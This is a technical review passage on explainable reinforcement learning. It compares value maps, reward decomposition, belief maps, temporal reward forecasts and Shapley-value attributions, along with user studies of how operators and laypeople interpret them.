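Saldiran and colleagues cite one author as arguing that value-based explanations are intrinsically problematic, but they don't explain why. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) objects that a value function sums expected rewards over many possible runs and an unlimited period, which hides when and where the agent expects to collect them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a component value of 10 could mean 0.1 points at every step for ever or 10 points at the next step. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that the future states behind a Q-value can't be recovered from the Q-function afterwards.

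These are objections to treating values as complete explanations. In reply, Saldiran and colleagues say that an explanation can do more than describe the inner workings of an agent that performs optimally. It can also reveal deficiencies and alert users when the agent's expectations differ from their own. On this view, even a wrong or incomplete forecast is worth plotting, because an odd forecast can lead a developer to a fault.

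The reply is reasonable but limited. HRA's false forecast of gold in CliffWorld, for example, led the researchers to discover why the agent kept hitting the wall. To make that discovery from incorrect component values, someone had to know what correct values should look like.

As a warning system, the maps can raise false alarms and miss real faults. Adding 0.1 to the LOS reward would cause a false alarm, because the dominant reward type would change while the policy stayed the same. The maps would miss a fault if the agent flew so badly from some positions that it expected only half as much of every reward, because the colours there would not change.

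Saldiran and colleagues found several suspicious patterns in one agent, but they didn't measure how often such patterns indicate real faults or how many faults the maps miss. Researchers could measure both by training agents with known faults, mixing them with sound agents, and asking developers to find the faulty ones. One group of developers could use the maps while another spent the same time watching simulations. Until someone does this, there is evidence that the maps can catch misbehaviour, but not that they do so reliably.

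In their survey, Milani and colleagues take a similar view of reward-based explanations in general. They accept that these may help laypeople understand how rewards affect an agent's decisions, but say that further explanatory steps are needed before anyone can act on the explanations.

### What an operator may conclude

How much an operator can infer from a map depends on which checks the developer has made:

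| Conclusion | Does the map support it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The networks forecast more reward of this type than of the others here" | Yes, if all component values are positive | Nothing |
| "The agent will mostly collect this type of reward from here" | Only as a prediction | A comparison with the rewards received in simulated runs |
| "The balance of expected rewards changes at this point" | Yes, for the values at which the other variables are fixed | Maps at other values |
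| "The agent chose this action because of this reward type" | No | The component values of the rejected actions |
| "The agent is in a good position here" | No | The total value, checked against results |
| "The agent can handle this situation safely" | No | Tests of its behaviour, with measures of safety that don't depend on its rewards |

A useful map for operators would state these limits beside the colours. Operators may also care more about what the agent will do next than about its expected rewards, and a map of chosen actions would show that more directly. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) includes action heat maps among the methods for explaining such agents. An action map beside a value map would show whether a change of colour on the value map comes with a change in behaviour. Often it won't, because the expected rewards can shift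 gradually while the agent keeps choosing the same action.

Saldiran and colleagues say that users can easily interpret their explanations and that the method improves operational readiness, coordination and strategic planning. These are expectations, because their study reports no test with pilots or other operators. A year later, Selmonaj and colleagues still described the lack of explainability as a constraint on using such agents in sensitive military contexts. They adapted explanation methods to air-combat scenarios to gain insight into the agents' decisions, but such insight doesn't show whether operators make better decisions with the explanations.

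In user studies of bar charts, people without AI training were able to learn an agent's priorities from component values. This is only indirect support for the maps, because the participants saw bars and didn't have to decide when to take over from an agent.

In interviews for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), one practitioner reported having to explain how saliency maps worked every time they presented them to end users. Even users who knew the technique could not easily see how the highlighted elements affected the decision. Another practitioner said that users who lack patience or background knowledge tend to rely too heavily on the explanation, and that this may be dangerous. A colour map could easily have both problems, since it looks simple but takes a good deal of knowledge to read correctly.

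A proper test would therefore need to include cases in which the map is misleading. Operators could supervise an agent in simulated flights, some with a map and some without, and decide when to take control. In some flights, the map would show a real fault in the agent. In others, it would look alarming although the agent flies well, or reassuring although the agent is about to fail. If the map led operators to better decisions in the first kind of flight but worse ones in the others, its value would depend on how common each kind is in practice.

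## Showing when, where and why a reward is expected, 2020 to 2026

A component value adds up all the future reward of one type, so very different futures can produce the same number. With a discount factor of 0.95, each of these futures gives a component value of −1 for crashes:

| What the agent expects | Calculation |
|---|---|
| A certain loss of 1 point at the next step | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| A 1% risk of losing 100 points at the next step | 0.01 × (−100) = −1 |
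| A certain loss of 4 points, 27 steps later | 0.95²⁷ × (−4) = 0.25 × (−4) = −1 |

The same expected penalty might represent a scratch, a small risk of disaster, or harm far enough in the future that an operator has plenty of time to take over. If the other component values were equal, a value map would show all three in the same colour. Since 2020, researchers have therefore also split forecasts by the states the agent expects to visit, by when it expects each reward, and by the inputs that affect the forecast.

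### Where the agent expects to go

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau and colleagues tried to identify the future states behind a Q-value. They used a simple example to prove that nobody can recover these states after ordinary training. An agent chooses between two branches, then between rewards of 1 and 2 on that branch, with no discounting. The best route along either branch earns 2, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever branch the agent takes.

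The proof covers only tasks with more than one optimal policy, but the difficulty is more general. A Q-value reduces a future that can involve any number of states to a single number, and states without rewards add nothing to that number.

Their solution is to learn a second quantity during training, which they call a belief map. For one state and action, the belief map lists how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the matching belief map H:

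H(s, a) ← (1 − α) H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′)]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a′ is the action with the highest total value in the new state. The rule is the same as for Q-values, except that it counts visits instead of rewards.

Multiplying the expected visits by the reward for each visit and adding up the results gives the Q-value. The delivery robot from the earlier sections provides an example, this time with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot is in the hall and is about to enter the corridor:

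| State and action | Expected visits | Parcel reward per visit | Charging reward per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, enter the corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, right-hand door | 0.9 | 6 | 0 |
| Corridor, left-hand door | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Component value | | 5.4 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a belief map can give a component value for any reward type that depends only on the state and action. A developer could define a new reward type after training and calculate its value under the existing policy. With ordinary reward decomposition, they would have to train a new component.

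If the agent keeps its Q-values and belief maps in tables and starts them all at zero, they match after every update, not just at the end of training. The belief maps therefore reproduce the agent's mistakes, which makes them useful for finding faults. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of experiences. It stopped drawing cards too early, and its belief maps showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. In a taxi game, they compared the maps for an agent's two best actions and found two equally good routes.

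The main drawback is the size of the maps. For a game in which a cart balances a pole, Yau and colleagues divided the possible situations into 162 states with two actions each. Each of the 324 combinations has its own map of 324 entries, which makes about 105,000 numbers in total. A neural network can estimate the maps when a table would be too large, but it starts from random weights, so the maps are no longer guaranteed to match the Q-values. Yau and colleagues say their method is best suited to small problems. For larger ones, they suggest replacing states with concepts, such as whether a chess move will lead to a pinned piece.

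A belief map shows where the agent expects to go from one starting state, so it is a local explanation, unlike a value map, which shows the reward the agent expects from many starting states. The two can look alike because both may use colours on a grid of states.

### Whether a simulation would show as much

A developer with a simulator could instead run the agent many times from the same state and record where it goes. In 2018, Van der Waa and colleagues proposed explanations based on such simulated runs. This method is better than belief maps for predicting what the agent will do, because simulated runs don't depend on the agent's forecasts being right.

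*What Did You Think Would Happen?* replies that belief maps show what the agent learned in training, which can differ from what happens when it runs. This may be because the environment has changed since training, the learning method is biased, or the agent trained on an unrepresentative set of stored experiences. For example, simulating the blackjack agent's hands would show how often it went over 21, but not that it expected to go over more often than it did.

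A mismatch between an agent's belief map and simulated runs is not always a fault in the agent. The cart and pole follow fixed rules, so every simulation from the same starting point gives the same run. The agent's belief map was much more spread out, which Yau and colleagues attribute to the coarse states it received. The agent could not tell apart slightly different positions that lead to different futures, so its uncertainty was reasonable.

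Simulation also requires a simulator or a model of the environment accurate enough to replace one. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out that small errors in a learned model build up over a long simulated run. They also criticise the 2018 method for showing only the most likely run, since an unlikely run may be the important one.

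### When the agent expects each reward

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the total value by time. In its opening example, a drone can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each or up a path to a treasure worth 4 points. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Delay in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total value |
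|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, to the coins | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up, to the treasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both paths give 4 points before discounting. Their total values are close, although one path gives a little reward at every step and the other gives it all at the end. Splitting the reward into coins and treasure would show what the drone expects to collect on each path, but not when it expects to collect it.

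Temporal reward decomposition gives the network several outputs for each action. The first forecasts the reward at the current step, the second forecasts the reward one step later, and so on. The last covers all the remaining rewards. The outputs add up to the total value, for the same reason that component values do.

To train the outputs, the algorithm takes the forecasts for the new state, discounts them, and moves each one a step further into the future. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the agent has just received no reward, and its forecasts in the new state are 1 now, 0 at the next step and 3 for everything later. The targets for the old state are 0 now, 0.9 at the next step, and 0.9 × (0 + 3) = 2.7 for everything later. The algorithm uses the next action with the highest total forecast for all the targets, so the forecasts describe a single policy.

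Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum of the outputs, but the individual outputs then failed to converge to the right rewards at each step. They checked their final method by comparing its totals with the original agents' Q-values. The two were close, but this check would miss a reward forecast for the wrong step.

The researchers converted existing agents for three Atari games instead of training new ones from scratch. The converted agents scored about as well as the originals (for example, 399 points against 387 in Breakout), but training ran about 10% slower.

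The charts have one bar for each of the next 40 steps, showing the reward the agent expects at that step. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the chart for one state had peaks every eight or nine steps because the player can't fire continuously. Training had capped each reward at 1, so the height of a bar was also the probability of a reward at that step. The first two peaks, at 6 and 15 steps, were narrow and high. Later peaks were spread over several steps because the agent could not predict the timing so far ahead.

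Subtracting one action's bars from another's shows whether a choice changes how much reward the agent expects or only when it expects it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent expected a reward sooner if it fired than if it did nothing. Doing nothing was expected to bring a similar reward slightly later, and the forecasts after that were the same. Comparing total values would have shown only a small advantage for firing.

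With the discount factor of 0.99 used for these agents, the first 40 steps would account for only a third of the total value of a constant reward at every step. The last output would contain the other two thirds without showing when those rewards are expected. Developers can look further ahead by making each output cover several steps, but this makes the timing less precise.

Towers and colleagues did not also split the rewards by type, but they suggested doing so in future work. The chart would then have one row of bars for each reward type. Like the bar charts of component values, it would describe only one state at a time.

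### The probability of named events

Ruggeri and colleagues developed a similar method, temporal policy decomposition, which can forecast events as well as rewards. For example, it can forecast the probability that the agent will run out of fuel at a particular step. If each kind of event has a fixed reward, multiplying the probabilities by these rewards gives the expected reward of each type at each step.

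Their algorithm learns how much reward, or how many events, to expect within one step, within two steps, and so on up to a chosen limit. Subtracting each forecast from the next gives the amount for each step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent expects no reward within two steps and 8.1 points within three. The third step must then contribute all 8.1 points. Rewards at that step are discounted to 0.81 of their original size, so the expected reward is 8.1 / 0.81 = 10.

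The algorithm can learn these forecasts for any existing policy, so it also works for agents that choose actions with a policy network.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination without running out of fuel. The taxi earns 10 points for the pick-up and 20 for the drop-off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Every move uses one unit of fuel, including the one in ten that fails because of traffic.

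The forecasts for two states that differed by a single unit of fuel were very different:

| Most likely steps for each event | 10 units of fuel | 9 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | Unlikely | 4 to 12 |
| Pick-up | 4 to 5 | 18 to 23 |
| Drop-off | 9 to 10 | 23 to 29 |

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi goes straight to the passenger and refuels only if traffic delays it early on, but with 9 it refuels first. Developers look for sudden switches like this on a value map, and the event forecasts show what the agent will do differently on each side of the switch. The researchers suggest that a developer who considers the first plan too risky could increase the penalty for running out of fuel.

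Another comparison was between driving south, which the agent chose, and driving east. Driving south would probably lead to a quick pick-up and drop-off, but it also had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at the sixth step. The agent preferred it because driving east was about as risky and took longer. An operator would care more about the 50% chance of failure than about which action was slightly better.

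The game was small enough for the researchers to calculate the correct probabilities. They compared these with the forecasts in states from 10,000 runs and concluded that the explanations were reliable. The average errors were tiny, with a mean squared error of about 0.000004 for the probability of running out of fuel after the agent's chosen action. But this probability is near zero at most steps, so even a poor method could have a low average error. The largest error was about 0.17 for chosen actions and 0.34 for rejected ones, and the latter could make a dangerous alternative look fairly safe.

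### Whether people could use the timing

*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the 40 forecasts in one sentence for readers without technical knowledge. The summaries were fluent but not always accurate. In one Breakout state, the highest bar was 0.27, meaning a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that step. GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick "with a high level of confidence", although its instructions explained that the numbers were probabilities. A newer model might avoid this mistake, but users should still check such summaries against the numbers.

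*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested the summaries on 100 people recruited online. The study used four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each trained with a different goal. One was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for every step it survived. The fourth lost points for every step until it died. Participants saw a state from the game with an explanation and had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

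| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary and chart of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The result for the reward summaries depends heavily on one goal. Participants correctly identified the agent whose goal was to die about half the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, only about 30% of answers were right. When the goal was to survive, participants chose eating dots (42 answers) more often than surviving (27). Both goals bring frequent small rewards, and participants could rarely tell them apart by the timing of those rewards.

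People also seemed unable to tell when they had understood a summary. They were right in 35.5% of the 31 answers they felt very confident about and 56.2% of the 16 they felt very unconfident about, though these numbers are small. Previous experience with AI didn't help either. Across all four explanations, people with such experience answered 33.0% of questions correctly, compared with 36.2% for the others.

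Participants rated the reward summaries lowest of the four for confidence, ease and understanding. Towers calls this ironic, because the summaries were meant to make the charts accessible, and suggests that the survey may not have explained them well enough. One participant did not see how the graph related to the game.

People did much better with component values in the studies by Septon and colleagues, but the bars in those studies were labelled with the reward types. In this survey, naming the rewards on the time charts would have given away the answer. Most participants learned little about an agent's purpose from timing alone, but timing may still be useful to people who already know what the rewards are for, such as developers or trained operators.

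### Which inputs a forecast depends on

A forecast may show that the agent expects a crash penalty in five steps, but not whether its speed or the car in front is the reason. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) divide the credit among the agent's inputs with a method called SVERL. It uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing credit.

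They illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together. If the parties join a coalition one by one, a party's credit is the share of all possible orders in which its joining turns a minority into a majority. Each party does so in a third of the orders, so all three receive equal credit despite their different sizes. SVERL treats the agent's inputs like the parties and measures how the result changes as each input becomes known.

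The result can be one of three things: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, or a prediction of the outcome. Beechey and colleagues show the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs and has two inputs, the direction and the distance on the sign. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but the route to the left is equally short. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right ends the run in failure. The car loses 1 point for each action and earns 10 for reaching the destination.

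| What SVERL explains | Neither input known | Both inputs known | Credit for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| First junction: return the car collects | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Second junction: return the car collects | 4 | 9 | +2.5 |
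| Second junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but makes no difference to its return. It lowers the prediction only because the car is still far from its destination. At the second junction, the sign is worth 5 points to the car, or 2.5 for each input, because without it the car would turn the wrong way half the time. But the sign raises the prediction by only half a point.

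A value map shows predictions, so it can fail to show where the agent's choice is critical. Beechey and colleagues give an extreme case from noughts and crosses. Their agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every state has a value of zero. In one state, the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The outcome explanation assigns the most credit to the opponent's two marks, since overlooking them would lose the game, while the prediction explanation assigns no credit to any square. A value map of this agent would look the same everywhere, even in states where one wrong move loses the game.

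The credit also depends on what the agent is assumed to do when an input is missing. In the road-sign example, if the car can infer the correct turn from the distance, hiding the direction doesn't affect its choice, and the two inputs share the credit. If the car ignores distances and turns at random without a direction, the direction receives all the credit. SVERL's standard assumption is that the agent acts as it does on average in the states it normally visits that match the known inputs. Beechey and colleagues stress that users need to understand this assumption to interpret the results.

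Exact calculations quickly become impractical because they cover every possible subset of inputs. Even a 16-square version of the puzzle game Minesweeper has 65,536 subsets and about 175,000 states, which the researchers describe as close to the limit. For larger problems, they outline approximations based on random samples but leave testing them to future work.

SVERL doesn't split rewards by type, but a developer could combine it with a method that does. Shapley values are additive, so an input's credits for each type of expected reward would add up to its credit for the total. A chart could then show that the distance to the next car accounts for most of the expected crash penalty. But the chart would need a bar for every combination of input and reward type, and could easily overload readers, as the combined displays tested by Anderson and colleagues did.

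### From single states to a map

None of these methods produces a global explanation by itself. Beechey and colleagues prove that the simplest way to get one, averaging the local explanations over the states the agent normally visits, always gives zero for SVERL's explanations of behaviour and predictions. In the road-sign example, each input lowers the predicted return by 0.25 at the first junction and raises it by 0.25 at the second, and the car visits both equally often, so the effects cancel. The average can be nonzero for explanations of outcomes, but the researchers are not sure what it would mean.

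A map avoids the problem because it keeps the states separate. To map the time-based methods' forecasts, a developer would need to reduce those for each state to one number that an operator can interpret, such as the probability of a crash within the next ten steps. If a crash ends the run, it can happen only once, so this probability is the sum of the forecasts for those ten steps. A grid of states shaded from light to dark by this probability would distinguish a 1% risk of disaster from a scratch that is certain to happen. Neither the size of the other rewards nor where the designers set their zero points would affect the shading.

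Such a map would still leave out the dangers that the agent avoids. The developer could show those on a second map, using the crash probability for the most dangerous action available in each state. In states that are light on the first map and dark on the second, safety depends on the agent choosing the right action. The second map would need more careful testing because it relies on forecasts for rejected actions, and those forecasts had the largest errors in the taxi game.
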